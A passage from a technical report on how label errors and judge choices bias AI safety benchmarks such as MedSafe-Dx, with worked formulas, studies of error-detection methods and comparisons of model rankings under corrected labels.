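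Linzmayer and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 the physicians' conflicting ratings and asked it to explain the disagreement and choose a level. An expert physician reviewed 20 of the most disputed cases. The expert scored the model's account of the uncertainty at least 4 out of 5 every time, but agreed with its chosen level in only 10 cases and with the panel's median in only 6. With one expert and 20 cases, this difference is weak evidence that the model chose better than the panel. The model's ability to explain the disagreement is more useful, because it could save the panel time even if people make the final decision.

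### Reviewers that are also contestants

The two AI reviewers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, are also second and fourth among the 20 models in MedSafe-Dx's October ranking. Fable also settled its own disagreements with Astra in both validation rounds. Claude Opus 5.5, which ranks first, helped the authors draft the labeling rules and settle disagreements in the 150-case audit.

A model can benefit, without cheating, from having helped to write the reference. If Fable tends to label a certain kind of chest pain as harmless, it will do so both as a reviewer and when it is tested, so its answers will match the reference. A model that judges those patients differently will lose points, even if its judgments are better.

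The effect on MedSafe-Dx is probably limited, because fixed rules produce the final labels and the reviewers only influenced which rules Cortico kept. In the second round, the rules matched the reviewers' verdicts in 196 of 203 cases. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no part in the process, scored 68.5, almost the same as Astra's 68.8. But the top five models are too close to separate statistically in Cortico's own analysis, so even a small advantage could decide their order. Cortico discloses the conflict, flags the three models' scores, and plans to use an adjudicator from outside the ranking in the next round.

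### Mistakes that raters share

Agreement is weak evidence of correctness when raters could be making the same mistakes. The two nurses who are each right about 85% of patients have a kappa of 0.49 if their mistakes are independent and 1 if their mistakes are identical, even though each is still wrong about 15% of patients. A third opinion from someone with different training would help more when the mistakes are identical, although the higher kappa would make those labels look better.

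People with the same training can share blind spots, as the nurses in the Hong Kong study may have done with six patients they placed in the slow queue. Language models may be more alike than people are, since their developers train them on much of the same text. Using models from two companies, as Cortico did, reduces the risk of shared blind spots but doesn't remove it.

The case description can also mislead everyone who reads it. One MedSafe-Dx case describes a patient's jaundice from pancreatic cancer as a "yellow skin lesion". Two reviewers who read that could easily agree on routine care, and so could most of the models being tested. The benchmark would then count those models as correct. The mistake is detectable only because the dataset records each patient's true disease.

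## How label errors bias a safety score

Wrong labels make a safety score less accurate, but they don't always change which model ranks first. Random errors mostly shrink the differences between models. If the errors are concentrated in one kind of case, or if a model's mistakes match the errors in the labels, the worse model can score higher.

### Random errors

Suppose that every case is either urgent or routine, and that a share *e* of the labels is flipped at random. A model with true accuracy *a* can score a point in two ways. Either the model and the label are both right, which happens for a share *a*(1 − *e*) of cases, or both are wrong, which happens for (1 − *a*)*e*. With only two possible answers, a wrong answer always matches a wrong label. Together:

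measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = *e* + *a*(1 − 2*e*)

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 82%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 74%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8, but the better model stays ahead, as it does for any two models when fewer than half of the labels are wrong. A builder who knows the error rate can recover the first model's true accuracy as (0.82 − 0.1) / (1 − 2 × 0.1) = 90%.

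The smaller gap is harder to detect. If the two models make their mistakes independently, a builder needs almost 60% more cases to tell the models apart with the same confidence, or about four times as many if a quarter of the labels are wrong.

The formula gives expected scores, so on a small test set the weaker model can still score higher by chance. It also assumes that a label is equally likely to be wrong whether the model's answer is right or wrong. This assumption often fails in real data, because borderline patients are hard for both annotators and models. An implausibly high score is one warning sign. With 10% random errors, even a perfect model would score only about 90%, so a model that scores 97% has probably learned to reproduce the errors.

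### Routine cases with urgent labels

Labels can also be wrong more often for one kind of case than another, for example when a rule exaggerates danger. Suppose a share *p* of patients truly need urgent care. The labels mark a share *r*₁ of these patients as urgent and a share *r*₀ of the routine patients as routine, so *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the labels' sensitivity and specificity. The model has sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*. We assume for now that, among patients with the same true need, the label's errors are independent of the model's.

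The patients labeled urgent are a mixture. A share *p r*₁ of all patients are urgent and correctly labeled, and the model escalates a fraction *s* of them. Another (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*₀) are routine patients with a wrong label, and the model escalates a fraction 1 − *c* of those. Therefore:

measured sensitivity = [*p r*₁ *s* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*₀)(1 − *c*)] / [*p r*₁ + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*₀)]

*Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) derives this formula for medical tests and a matching one for specificity.

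If half of 2,000 patients are urgent and the labels have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, the labels mark 900 urgent patients and 300 routine ones as urgent.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True sensitivity | 95% | 93% |
| True specificity | 80% | 30% |
| Escalated, of the 900 urgent patients labeled urgent | 855 | 837 |
| Escalated, of the 300 routine patients labeled urgent | 60 | 210 |
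| **Measured sensitivity** | **76%** | **87%** |
| Measured specificity | 71% | 27% |

Model B misses 70 of the 1,000 truly urgent patients, and model A misses 50. But B looks much safer because it escalates nearly everyone, so it agrees with most of the wrong labels. Model A loses points for correctly not escalating 240 routine patients.

Measured sensitivity is an average of the model's true sensitivity and its over-escalation rate, weighted by the shares of "urgent" labels that are right and wrong, here 75% and 25%. A's true sensitivity is only 2 points higher than B's, while B's over-escalation rate is 50 points higher than A's, so B scores higher whenever more than about 4% of the urgent labels are wrong. The problem gets worse when urgent cases are rare, because a larger share of the urgent labels then belongs to routine patients. If only 10% of patients were urgent, A's measured sensitivity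 would be 39% and B's would be 76%.

The measured specificity of 27% still reveals B's problem, but a combined score may hide it again. If a miss adds 7 penalty points and an over-escalation adds 1, the true penalties are 550 for A and 1,190 for B. Scored against these labels, A gets 2,230 and B gets 1,654, so B appears better. Escalating all 2,000 patients would get 800, the lowest penalty of the three, although its true penalty is 1,000.

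Labels can also err in the other direction, missing some urgent patients but never marking a routine one as urgent. Every patient labeled urgent then really is urgent, so measured sensitivity is correct. But measured specificity is wrong, because a model that catches an overlooked emergency is scored as over-escalating.

### Errors that a model shares with the labels

The analysis so far assumes that the label and the model err independently within each group of patients. If their errors are correlated, even labels that are mostly right can favour a bad model.

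Suppose that 10 of 100 patients are having a heart attack without chest pain, and that the reference standard mislabels all ten as routine but is right about the other 90. Model C makes the same ten mistakes and no others. Model D recognises all ten heart attacks but needlessly escalates five other patients. D is right for 95 patients and C for 90, but C scores 100% and D scores 85%, because the benchmark counts D's ten correct heart attack diagnoses as errors along with its five real ones.

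This follows from a simple count. A model loses a point whenever exactly one of the two, model or label, is wrong. If the model is wrong on a share *m* of cases, the label on a share *e*, and both on a share *k*, then:

measured accuracy = 1 − (*m* + *e* − 2*k*)

Each shared error therefore helps the model twice, because it hides one of the model's mistakes and the model keeps a point it would have lost by answering correctly. If the errors are independent, *k* equals *m* × *e*, and the formula becomes the one for random errors.

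Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades, because few diseases have a perfect test. Storey, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, illustrate it with an imaginary new typhoid test with a true sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The usual reference is blood culture, which finds only about half of infected patients but gives no false positives. They assume 20% of the patients tested have typhoid.

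| Reference for the same new test | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Blood culture, independent errors | 80% | 82% |
| Blood culture, errors correlated at 0.4 in infected patients | 96% | 84% |
| Another test (85% sensitive and specific), independent errors | 51% | 87% |

The two tests' errors could plausibly be correlated, for example if both tend to miss patients with few bacteria in their blood. The new test would then look nearly perfect because most of the patients it misses would also test negative on the reference test.

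A label error that affects all the models in a benchmark equally may not change their order. Menten and Lesaffre (2015), in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, simulated two tests scored against the same imperfect reference. In realistic settings, the estimated difference in sensitivity or specificity was only slightly biased. The bias was strong only when one test's errors closely followed the reference's errors and the other test's errors did not.

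Models A and B reversed order even with independent errors because they differ by 50 points in specificity and the labels mark 30% of routine patients as urgent. If two models have the same specificity and the errors are independent, the formula preserves their order but shrinks the gap. Medical tests that compete for the same use are probably closer in specificity than A and B. Language models may differ more than such tests do, since some are far quicker than others to send a patient to hospital.

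*Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) calculates how diagnostic models score against AI-generated labels when the label errors and model errors overlap as much as possible, and when they overlap as little as possible. The same calculation for the 2,000 patients above gives a measured sensitivity between 71% and 92% for A, and between 69% and 100% for B. The error rates of the labels and the models are therefore not enough to tell which model would look safer.

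When an AI generates the labels, its errors are unlikely to overlap equally with those of every model being scored. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used one judge model's answers as the key for scoring others. Models less accurate than the judge scored too high, especially those from the same company or family, because the key marked their shared errors as correct. Models more accurate than the judge scored too low. This bias is the main risk when a ranking includes an AI reviewer or a closely related model.

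### Correcting a score for bad labels

If the labels' sensitivity and specificity are known, a builder can invert the formula to correct the apparent results. Sherwin gives an invented example with an apparent sensitivity of 76% and an apparent specificity of 80%. If the reference is 90% sensitive and 85% specific, the corrected values are 91% and 86%. If the reference is instead 75% sensitive and 90% specific, Sherwin reports corrected values of 85% and 100%. Without rounding, the formula gives 101.5% for that last figure, which is impossible and suggests that the assumed figures don't fit the data.

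The correction also requires the test's errors to be independent of the reference's. Sherwin considers this reasonable if the two work by different mechanisms, which is hard to argue for two language models. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* tried several published corrections on simulated tests whose errors were correlated with the reference's, and all of them performed poorly. Latent class analysis estimates the accuracy of several tests together without treating any of them as perfect. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that its estimates are also biased if it wrongly assumes independence, and that the bias grows as the dependence gets stronger.

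Comparing models is harder than scoring one, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains for AI judges. Correcting a judge's verdicts requires some human-labeled answers, and a correction that works for one model's answers may not work for another's. Using the same correction for all models would leave any model the judge favors with its advantage.

### How confident learning finds suspects

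Fixing the labels themselves avoids these assumptions, but someone first has to find the wrong ones. Confident learning, a widely used method, chooses which labels people should check first. It has four steps:

1. Split the data into parts and train a model on all but one of them. The model then predicts the labels of the part it hasn't seen. Repeat until every case has a prediction.
2. For each label, calculate how confident the model is on average in cases that carry it. Suppose it gives the patients labeled urgent an 80% probability of being urgent on average.
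3. Count the cases that carry a different label but reach this average. A patient labeled routine with a 90% probability of being urgent counts as a likely error, and one with 60% does not. These counts give an estimate of how many labels of each kind are wrong.
4. Flag that number of cases, starting with those where the model most strongly prefers another label.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied the method to ten standard datasets of images, text and sound. Five crowdworkers checked each flagged item, or a sample of the flagged items in the two largest datasets. They confirmed an average of 51% of the flagged items they checked as errors, for an average error rate of at least 3.3%. The rate was about 6% for ImageNet, a photo collection that was then the leading test of image recognition.

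Correcting these errors left the order of 34 ImageNet models practically unchanged. But on the mislabeled images alone, correcting them almost reversed the order. NASNet-large fell from first to 29th, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The larger models had apparently learned to reproduce the labels' typical mistakes. The researchers then removed correctly labeled images at random to see how common mislabeled ones would have to be to affect a choice between models. ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 when the mislabeled share rose from 2.9% to about 9%.

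This is the best-known evidence that label errors can favour the wrong model, but part of the reversal comes from the test's design. A model that predicts the wrong label for a picture can't also predict the corrected one, so a high score on one set of labels tends to mean a low score on the other. Northcutt and colleagues also used ResNet-50 to select suspected label errors and propose corrections on ImageNet, and ResNet-50 itself rose from 20th to second on the corrected labels. They leave open why larger models did worse on them.

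Later work on images suggests that corrections can change many individual grades without changing the ranking much. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), replacing the labels of one difficult ImageNet test raised a model's accuracy only from 64.3% to 65.3%. But 26% of its errors became correct answers and 13% of its correct answers became errors, so about 18% of all its grades changed. The study also had AI judges correct the labels of a sample of 598 images. The old and new model rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.90, so about 95% of pairs of models kept their order. However, *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) found that corrections substantially changed the ranking of language models that write database queries.

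### Wrong labels in data about harmful content

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, looked for label errors in 11 datasets for training harmless language models. Their method compares each text with others that have similar meanings. For example, if a comment is labeled harmless but most of its nearest neighbours are labeled toxic, the method flags the label as a possible error. They flagged and relabeled 6.16% of the items on average, ranging from about 2% in one set of obscene comments to 15% in a dataset based on Anthropic's harmlessness data.

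The two highest error rates, 15% and 12%, are for datasets that Zhu and colleagues had labeled partly by rule. The other nine datasets average 4.5%. In Anthropic's data, annotators had chosen the less harmful of two conversations. Zhu and colleagues labeled the chosen one harmless and the other harmful, although both could be harmful. The other dataset contains attempts to provoke a chatbot. They split its long conversations into single exchanges and gave each exchange the label of the whole conversation. As a result, one exchange was labeled harmful even though the user just asks for help with a plan and the chatbot asks what kind of plan.

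These rates count suspected errors, some of which may be correct labels. In a dataset of online comments labeled for toxicity, annotators rechecked 1,000 comments that Zhu and colleagues' method had flagged and 1,000 that it had not. They found 415 errors in the flagged sample and 189 in the unflagged one. The method flags only about 5% of all comments, so the unflagged sample represents a far larger group. Weighting the samples by the size of the groups they represent gives a total error rate of about 20%, and the method finds only about a tenth of those errors. Zhu and colleagues conclude that it finds 69%, which is 415 of the 604 errors in the two samples combined, without weighting.

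Automatic relabeling also looks risky. Annotators judged that 585 of the 1,000 flagged comments had correct labels before the method changed them. A model trained on the relabeled data still did better on the comments that people had rechecked, so the changes may help in training. Such mistakes matter more in a benchmark, because each label determines whether an answer counts as safe.

The annotators may also have defined toxicity differently from the original raters, and an audit can't always distinguish an error from a change of definition. *CourtGuard* (2026) reports that 14.67% of labels were flipped in BeaverTails, a collection of conversations with a chatbot, whereas Zhu and colleagues had changed 6.96%. CourtGuard is an AI system that checks content against written policies, in this case those of OpenAI and the industry group MLCommons. The rule for changing a label was strict, since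 three people had to agree with the system's reasoning, but they weren't judging blind, and the policies weren't the ones the original annotators had used. The audit also concentrated on content labeled harmless that the system classified as harmful, so it provides little evidence about the opposite error.

### Why systematic errors escape

Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the case's true class. Under this assumption, all urgent patients are equally likely to be mislabeled as routine, whatever their symptoms. *AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of methods for finding label errors, contrasts this with the more realistic assumption that the chance also depends on the case's features.

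The difference matters for patients with anaemia and black stools, whose bleeding needs urgent attention. Suppose a dataset contains 100 such patients and 10 are wrongly labeled routine. A model trained on the data will give similar patients about a 90% probability of being urgent, so the 10 errors will stand out. If a rule instead labels all 100 routine, the model will predict routine even for patients it hasn't seen, because the same error is in every part of the data. The predictions then match the labels, and the method flags none of these patients.

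The result is worse if the rule mislabels only 90 of the 100 bleeding patients as routine. The model then gives these patients a 10% probability of being urgent, so the 10 correct labels look like the mistakes. Comparing neighbours has the same weakness, because most of a bleeding patient's neighbours would be labeled routine. A builder who accepted the suggested corrections would change the 10 correct labels to wrong ones.

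Experts also found problems with 16% of the labels in a sample of ImageNet pictures that confident learning had not flagged. Northcutt and colleagues therefore estimate that nearly 20% of ImageNet's labels are wrong, not 6%. Benchmarks built from ImageNet have inherited such errors. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) reports that, on images where two unrelated models agreed, error rates in these benchmarks were 1.7 to 5.8 times as high as in ImageNet.

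A second test set from the same source gives little protection against bias from label errors. *SALUS* (2026) examined a database-query benchmark with a public and a hidden test set. Systems too close to separate on the public set kept their order on the hidden one far more often than chance would explain. A consistent order normally suggests a real difference between systems, but it could also mean that both sets contain the same kinds of labeling error and give higher scores to the same systems for matching them.

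### Newer ways to find wrong labels

A model that has trained on wrong labels for long enough memorises them, so its predictions no longer reveal the errors. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) look instead at how a case would change the model's parameters if training continued. This change shrinks once the model memorises the label, but its pattern still resembles that of the true class. Their method flags a case if the pattern fits better under another label. It found 31% to 72% of the memorised errors, while checking whether predictions disagreed with the labels found almost none. Of the method's flags, 94% to 98% were correct.

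Confident learning was about as good as the new method at separating wrong labels from right ones, but it required training four more models. The new method misses many subtle errors. In a test with 1,000 categories, it found 97% of the labels that had been switched to a random species but only 49% of those switched to a related one. The experiments didn't include safety labels, but urgent and routine versions of the same illness are more like related species, so results on safety labels could be closer to 49%.

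AI judges can examine the case itself instead of relying on patterns in the labels, but they also miss errors. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, they missed about a third of the wrong labels a human annotator found in one image set and nearly all of those found in another.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a method from school examinations that estimates test-takers' ability and question difficulty together. A question that strong candidates fail more often than weak ones may have a wrong answer key. When the researchers read the items they had flagged, they found that the most common fault came from the rules used to build or check the benchmark. For example, one benchmark paired a short preferred answer with a detailed answer containing a deliberate error, but the short answer sometimes had so little detail that the flawed one was more useful to the user.

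This method also depends on models' answers differing from the answer key. If the strongest models give the same wrong answer as the key, the question looks normal. Finding such an error requires evidence from outside the labels and the models' answers, such as the attacks that Zhang and Chen's agent ran against each supposedly vulnerable function.

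## When labels change which model looks safest

Between January and October 2026, Cortico corrected the labels of MedSafe-Dx, and the two models at the top of the January ranking fell to ninth and 18th place. Cortico also changed the scoring, the prompt, the patients and the list of models. These changes explain at least part of the fall, so it can't be attributed to the labels alone.

### The January and October rankings

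In January, Cortico ranked 11 models by their safety pass rate on 250 cases. GPT-5.2 came first with 97.6% and Claude Haiku 4.5 second with 95.6%. They over-escalated 71.3% and 66.0% of the routine cases, which did not lower their pass rates. Across all 11 models, those that over-escalated more tended to rank higher, with a rank correlation of 0.82. (A rank correlation is 1 if two lists have the same order, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.) Unusable answers contribute to this correlation, because they failed the case without counting as escalations. Among the seven models with almost no unusable answers, the correlation is about 0.6.

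In early September, Techcouver still reported that GPT-5.2 had the highest pass rate. Three weeks later, Cortico published a ranking of 20 models on 900 new cases. On the new scale, 100 is perfect and 0 is the score for escalating every patient as a possible heart attack. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 73.5, GPT-5.2 is ninth with 60.9, and Haiku is 18th with 19.9. Llama 4 Maverick, which was second to GPT-5.2 on an intermediate leaderboard, is 19th with 11.9.

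GPT-5.2 fell mainly because of new competitors and new scoring. None of the eight models now ahead of it was on the January board, and it still beats the two January models that Cortico tested again, Haiku and gpt-oss-120b. It also still misses very few serious cases, which is what the January score rewarded. In October it missed 13 of 640, one more than Opus 5.5, so a ranking by misses alone would put it joint second. It is ninth because it over-escalated 40.4% of the benign cases, compared with 27% to 33% for the eight models above it. Both rankings use the same answers and labels, so the difference between second and ninth place comes from the scoring.

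Haiku's fall has a different explanation, because it would also rank 18th on misses alone. It missed 96 serious cases, including 20 of the 25 patients with epiglottitis, a throat swelling that can close the airway. The earlier labels also treated epiglottitis as dangerous, so the new labels are unlikely to explain those misses. Haiku also escalated fewer patients, 65% in October compared with 83% in January, even though the share labeled urgent had risen from 62% to 71%. The new answer format may be responsible, because in October a model had to flag a dangerous condition by name to escalate, and flagging a mild condition counted as a miss.

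Haiku also went from about 10 points ahead of gpt-oss-120b in January to 14 points behind in October, and both gaps are too large to be chance. This is the only reversal among the three models that appear on both boards, and the published figures don't show whether the labels caused it.

### The effect of scoring and unusable answers

The table rescores the January counts with October's penalties (7 for a miss, 1 for an over-escalation, with urgent and routine cases weighted equally), keeping the answers and labels fixed. It leaves out the small penalty for naming the wrong danger. The middle ranking treats an unusable answer as a decision for routine care, as Cortico did in October, and the last ranking ignores unusable answers.

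| Model | January pass rate | Usable answers | January rank | Rank with October penalties | Same, usable answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97.6% | 100% | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95.6% | 100% | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 94.0% | 100% | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 90.4% | 93% | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.6% | 100% | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.2% | 100% | 6 | 8 | 9 |
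| gpt-oss-120b | 85.2% | 100% | 7 (tie) | 5 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 85.2% | 100% | 7 (tie) | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-5 mini | 84.8% | 88% | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.0% | 90% | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 62.4% | 74% | 11 | 11 | 5 |

Under the new penalties, no model's rank changes by more than two places. Only GPT-5 Chat and GPT-5.2 would do better than a program that escalates everyone, which shows how cautious the models were as a group.

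Unusable answers have a much larger effect. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came last in January, but it gave no usable answer in 41 of the 50 urgent cases counted against it. If unusable answers were excluded, it would rank fifth, and GPT-5 mini would rise from ninth to fourth. Excluding them may make both models look safer than they are if they tended to fail on harder patients. Often returning nothing usable is also a real fault in a tool, but it has little to do with medical judgment, and a retry can often fix it. In October, Cortico asked again whenever it couldn't read an answer, and only 2 of 18,000 answers remained unreadable. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came fifth.

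Cortico's January tables treat unusable answers inconsistently. The case breakdown gives Gemini 2.0 Flash a pass rate of 89.6% instead of 80.0%. The difference is 24 cases, the same as the number of unusable answers from that model, so this table apparently counted them all as passes. That would move Gemini 2.0 Flash from tenth place to fifth or sixth without changing any labels.

### The same answers under two judgments

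Better evidence about the labels comes from the audit of 150 cases, in which Cortico compared the penalties that seven models had received with the AI-written reference. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model that ranks seventh on the October board, had lost points on 66 answers under the old labels. According to the reference, 16 of those answers (24%) were unsafe, and one of nine penalties for a full miss was justified. Only about a sixth of the points that Terra lost were for answers the reference rated unsafe.

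According to the reference, 88 of the 147 full-miss charges against the other six models (60%) were correct. Terra had only nine charges, but if they had been correct at the same rate, the chance of so few being upheld would be less than 1%. The old labels were therefore especially misleading about Terra.

Terra's rank could still be correct, because label errors that affect all models equally don't change their order. Suppose that bad labels wrongly count eight extra mistakes against every model. A model with one real mistake is then charged with nine, of which 11% are real, and a model with 72 real mistakes is charged with 80, of which 90% are real. Label errors account for most of the better model's penalties because it makes few real mistakes, but the gap between the two models is still 71 and their order is the same.

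The reference may also have favoured Terra, because one of its two reviewers, GPT-6 Astra, is also from OpenAI.

Cortico also applied its new rules to the 150 audited cases. The share of full-miss charges that agreed with the reference rose from 57% to 81%, and the share of unsafe answers that received no penalty fell from 43% to 24%. Cortico says these figures are optimistic because it designed the rules using the same cases. The figures suggest that the new labels are better, but they don't include a ranking of the seven models under each set of labels.

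### Rescoring saved answers

The decisive test is to score the same answers under both sets of labels. It needs no new model runs. In the workflow that Van Oyen and Mirza-Haq describe, one program saves a model's answers to a file and another compares that file with the labels. The January tables list a saved file for each of the 11 models, along with a short code that reveals whether anyone has altered it. The test would have four steps:

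1. Apply the October rules to the 250 January patients, so that each has an old label and a new one.
2. Leave out the patients that the new rules set aside, so that both sets of labels cover the same cases.
3. Score every model twice with the same formula, once against each set of labels.
4. Resample the patients many times to see whether any change in the order is larger than chance would produce.

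Repeating the third step with both the old and new scoring formulas would give four rankings, which would separate the effect of the labels from that of the scoring. The October formula might need adapting, because it also checks which danger a model named.

The second step needs care because leaving out patients can change the ranking by itself. Cortico's rules set aside about a quarter of the adults in the DDXPlus test data, and these are harder cases. In the audit, 27.0% of answers on set-aside cases were unsafe according to the reference, compared with 14.8% on the cases Cortico kept. The difference was even larger for the two strongest models. A builder should therefore also report the old-label ranking on all 250 patients, to show how much of the change comes from leaving patients out.

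Cortico's change log records no such rescoring. Instead, Cortico reran GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick on the new patients. The results show how the two models compare with newer ones, but not how the old labels affected the two models' ranks.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* ran this kind of test on image recognition. It rescored the saved predictions of 103 models against corrected labels, and models in the top ten moved by up to two places. Shifts that small matter little to someone choosing among ten good models, but they can easily change which one ranks first. A medical benchmark could be affected more or less, depending on whether its label errors match the errors some models tend to make.

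### The corrected MSSBench split

Barrios and Barrios kept the labels but changed the set of cases, using only the 88 pairs from the chat part of MSSBench in which image size does not reveal the label. They report a rank correlation of 0.71 between the rankings of 14 small open models on the full set and on these pairs. Most models stayed within a few places, but Qwen3.5-0.8B rose from 13th to fifth and the much larger Qwen3.5-9B fell from fourth to ninth.

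The seven commercial models show a similar pattern:

| Model | Accuracy on all 600 pairs (rank) | Accuracy on the 88 corrected pairs (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.4% (1) | 92.0% (1) |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 81.8% (2) | 81.8% (4) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 79.2% (3) | 79.5% (5) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78.8% (4) | 83.0% (3) |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 78.3% (5) | 84.1% (2) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.2% (6) | 71.0% (6) |
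| GPT-6 Luna | 65.8% (7) | 66.5% (7) |

The top model and the bottom two keep their places. The four in between change order, but their new order is mostly noise, because only 4.6 points separate them on the corrected pairs and Barrios and Barrios consider differences of up to 4.5 points there too small to trust.

Even the correlation of 0.71 is hard to interpret, because any sample of 88 pairs would reorder the models somewhat. Comparing it with the correlations from many random sets of 88 pairs from the same benchmark would help show how much the image-size cue mattered. If the random sets typically had a correlation of 0.95 with the full set, the cue would have mattered a lot, but if they had 0.75, it would have mattered very little.

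### Changing the judge

MedSafe-Dx compares a model's decision directly with a label. Most benchmarks of harmful content cannot do this because the model answers in free text. Usually all of their prompts are considered harmful, and a judge, often another language model, decides whether each response was safe. Replacing the judge has much the same effect as relabeling because it changes the verdicts but not the responses.

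Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) did this systematically in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*. They took five benchmarks that base their harm categories on AI companies' usage policies, and separated each one's prompts from its scorer, meaning the judge model with its instructions and scale. They then applied every scorer to every set of prompts, giving 25 combinations. Each of 13 open models answered each prompt only once, so all five scorers judged the same responses.

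The five scorers had very different standards. On the prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, that benchmark's own scorer marked 97% of responses as unsafe, because it counts almost any answer as unsafe. The JailbreakBench scorer, which looks for specific harmful details, marked about 12% of the same responses as unsafe. The other three scorers marked between 29% and 45% as unsafe.

A stricter scorer may lower every model's score by a similar amount and leave the ranking unchanged. Khan and Hadfield-Menell therefore compared ranks, leaving out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer because it barely distinguished between models. Gemma-2 was always among the three safest models, and two models modified to stop refusing requests were always among the four least safe. In the middle of the ranking, a model adapted for financial questions moved across nine of the 13 places depending on the scorer,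 and two other specialised models moved across six.

These ranges come from changing both prompts and scorers. A model's measured rate of unsafe responses typically had a standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points when the scorer changed, compared with 9.9 when the prompts changed. But the scorer had the larger effect for only eight of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the result suggestive.

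The disputed responses were mostly borderline. For example, one type of prompt asks how surveillance cameras can be used to obtain private information. Some scorers penalize any substantial explanation, while others penalize only steps that someone could follow. Both positions are reasonable, whereas labeling a bleeding patient routine is a clear mistake. A builder has to decide which responses count as harmful, and models that tend to explain will rank lower if any substantial explanation counts.

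### Agreement between judges and unstable ranks

Even when two judges agree on most responses, the ranking of models can remain uncertain. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) tested 26 models with up to 4 billion parameters. Two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, rated the same responses from 16 of these models as harmful (0), ambiguous (0.5) or safe (1).

| | HarmBench | Simple Safety Tests |
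|---|---|---|
| Responses rated by both judges | 6,400 | 1,600 |
| Same rating from both | 75% | 81% |
| One says harmful, the other safe | 4% | 11% |
| Only one says ambiguous | 21% | 8% |
| Rated ambiguous by GPT-4o / Llama | 55% / 47% | 6% / 3% |
| Average range of a model's rank, GPT-4o / Llama | 7.4 / 4.5 places | 0.8 / 1.2 places |

The last row shows how far a model's rank moves when the ratings stay the same but the scoring of ambiguous responses changes. Shaik and colleagues counted these responses as harmful, safe or something in between, or excluded them. Suppose one model's responses are 10% harmful, 20% safe and 70% ambiguous, and another's are 30% harmful, 60% safe and 10% ambiguous. If ambiguous responses count as safe, the first model looks safer, with 90% safe responses against 70%. If they count as harmful, it looks less safe, with 20% against 60%. If they are excluded,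 the models tie at two-thirds safe. On HarmBench, where about half of the ratings are ambiguous, this choice moves the average model by several places, whichever judge supplies the ratings.

The two judges also differed systematically, despite their 75% agreement. Llama rated 997 of the HarmBench responses as harmful and GPT-4o only 432. Both rated 234 as harmful, about 20% of the 1,195 that at least one of them did. Most of their agreement was therefore on responses that both considered safe or ambiguous.

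Small models often produce irrelevant or incoherent text, which is neither harmful nor a refusal. Shaik and colleagues found much less ambiguity in published results for larger models, so the rankings of leading models probably depend less on how such text is labeled.

### Whether safety benchmarks agree with each other

If several benchmarks measure the same construct, they should rank models in a similar order. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, using 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of which concern safety. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, such as refusal, bias or reasoning. After excluding eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, they calculated the rank correlation for every pair of the remaining benchmarks.

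Benchmarks of the same ability, such as reasoning, consistently ranked models similarly, but benchmarks of the same safety concept often did not. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations between benchmarks were close to zero or negative, so the model that looks safest on one benchmark may look mediocre on another with the same stated purpose.

Benchmarks that score answers the same way tended to agree more closely than benchmarks named after the same concept. When Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks of refusal, reasoning and comprehension, those that use an AI judge tended to agree with one another. The rankings from a multiple-choice refusal benchmark were closer to those from other multiple-choice tests than to those from the refusal benchmarks with AI judges. Similarly, scores for gender bias and racial bias on the same benchmark were more alike than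 scores for gender bias on two different benchmarks.

Even if all its labels are correct, a benchmark can rank models misleadingly because it measures the wrong thing. Some benchmarks may have this problem, including BBQ, a common test of social bias. It asks questions such as which of two people is strong, given only that they go to the gym together. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may get this wrong, but so may a model that reasons badly, and the BBQ accuracy ranking is closer to the rankings from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks.

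Desai and colleagues also found a strong negative correlation between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones that look dangerous. MedSafe-Dx has the same tension between misses and over-escalations.

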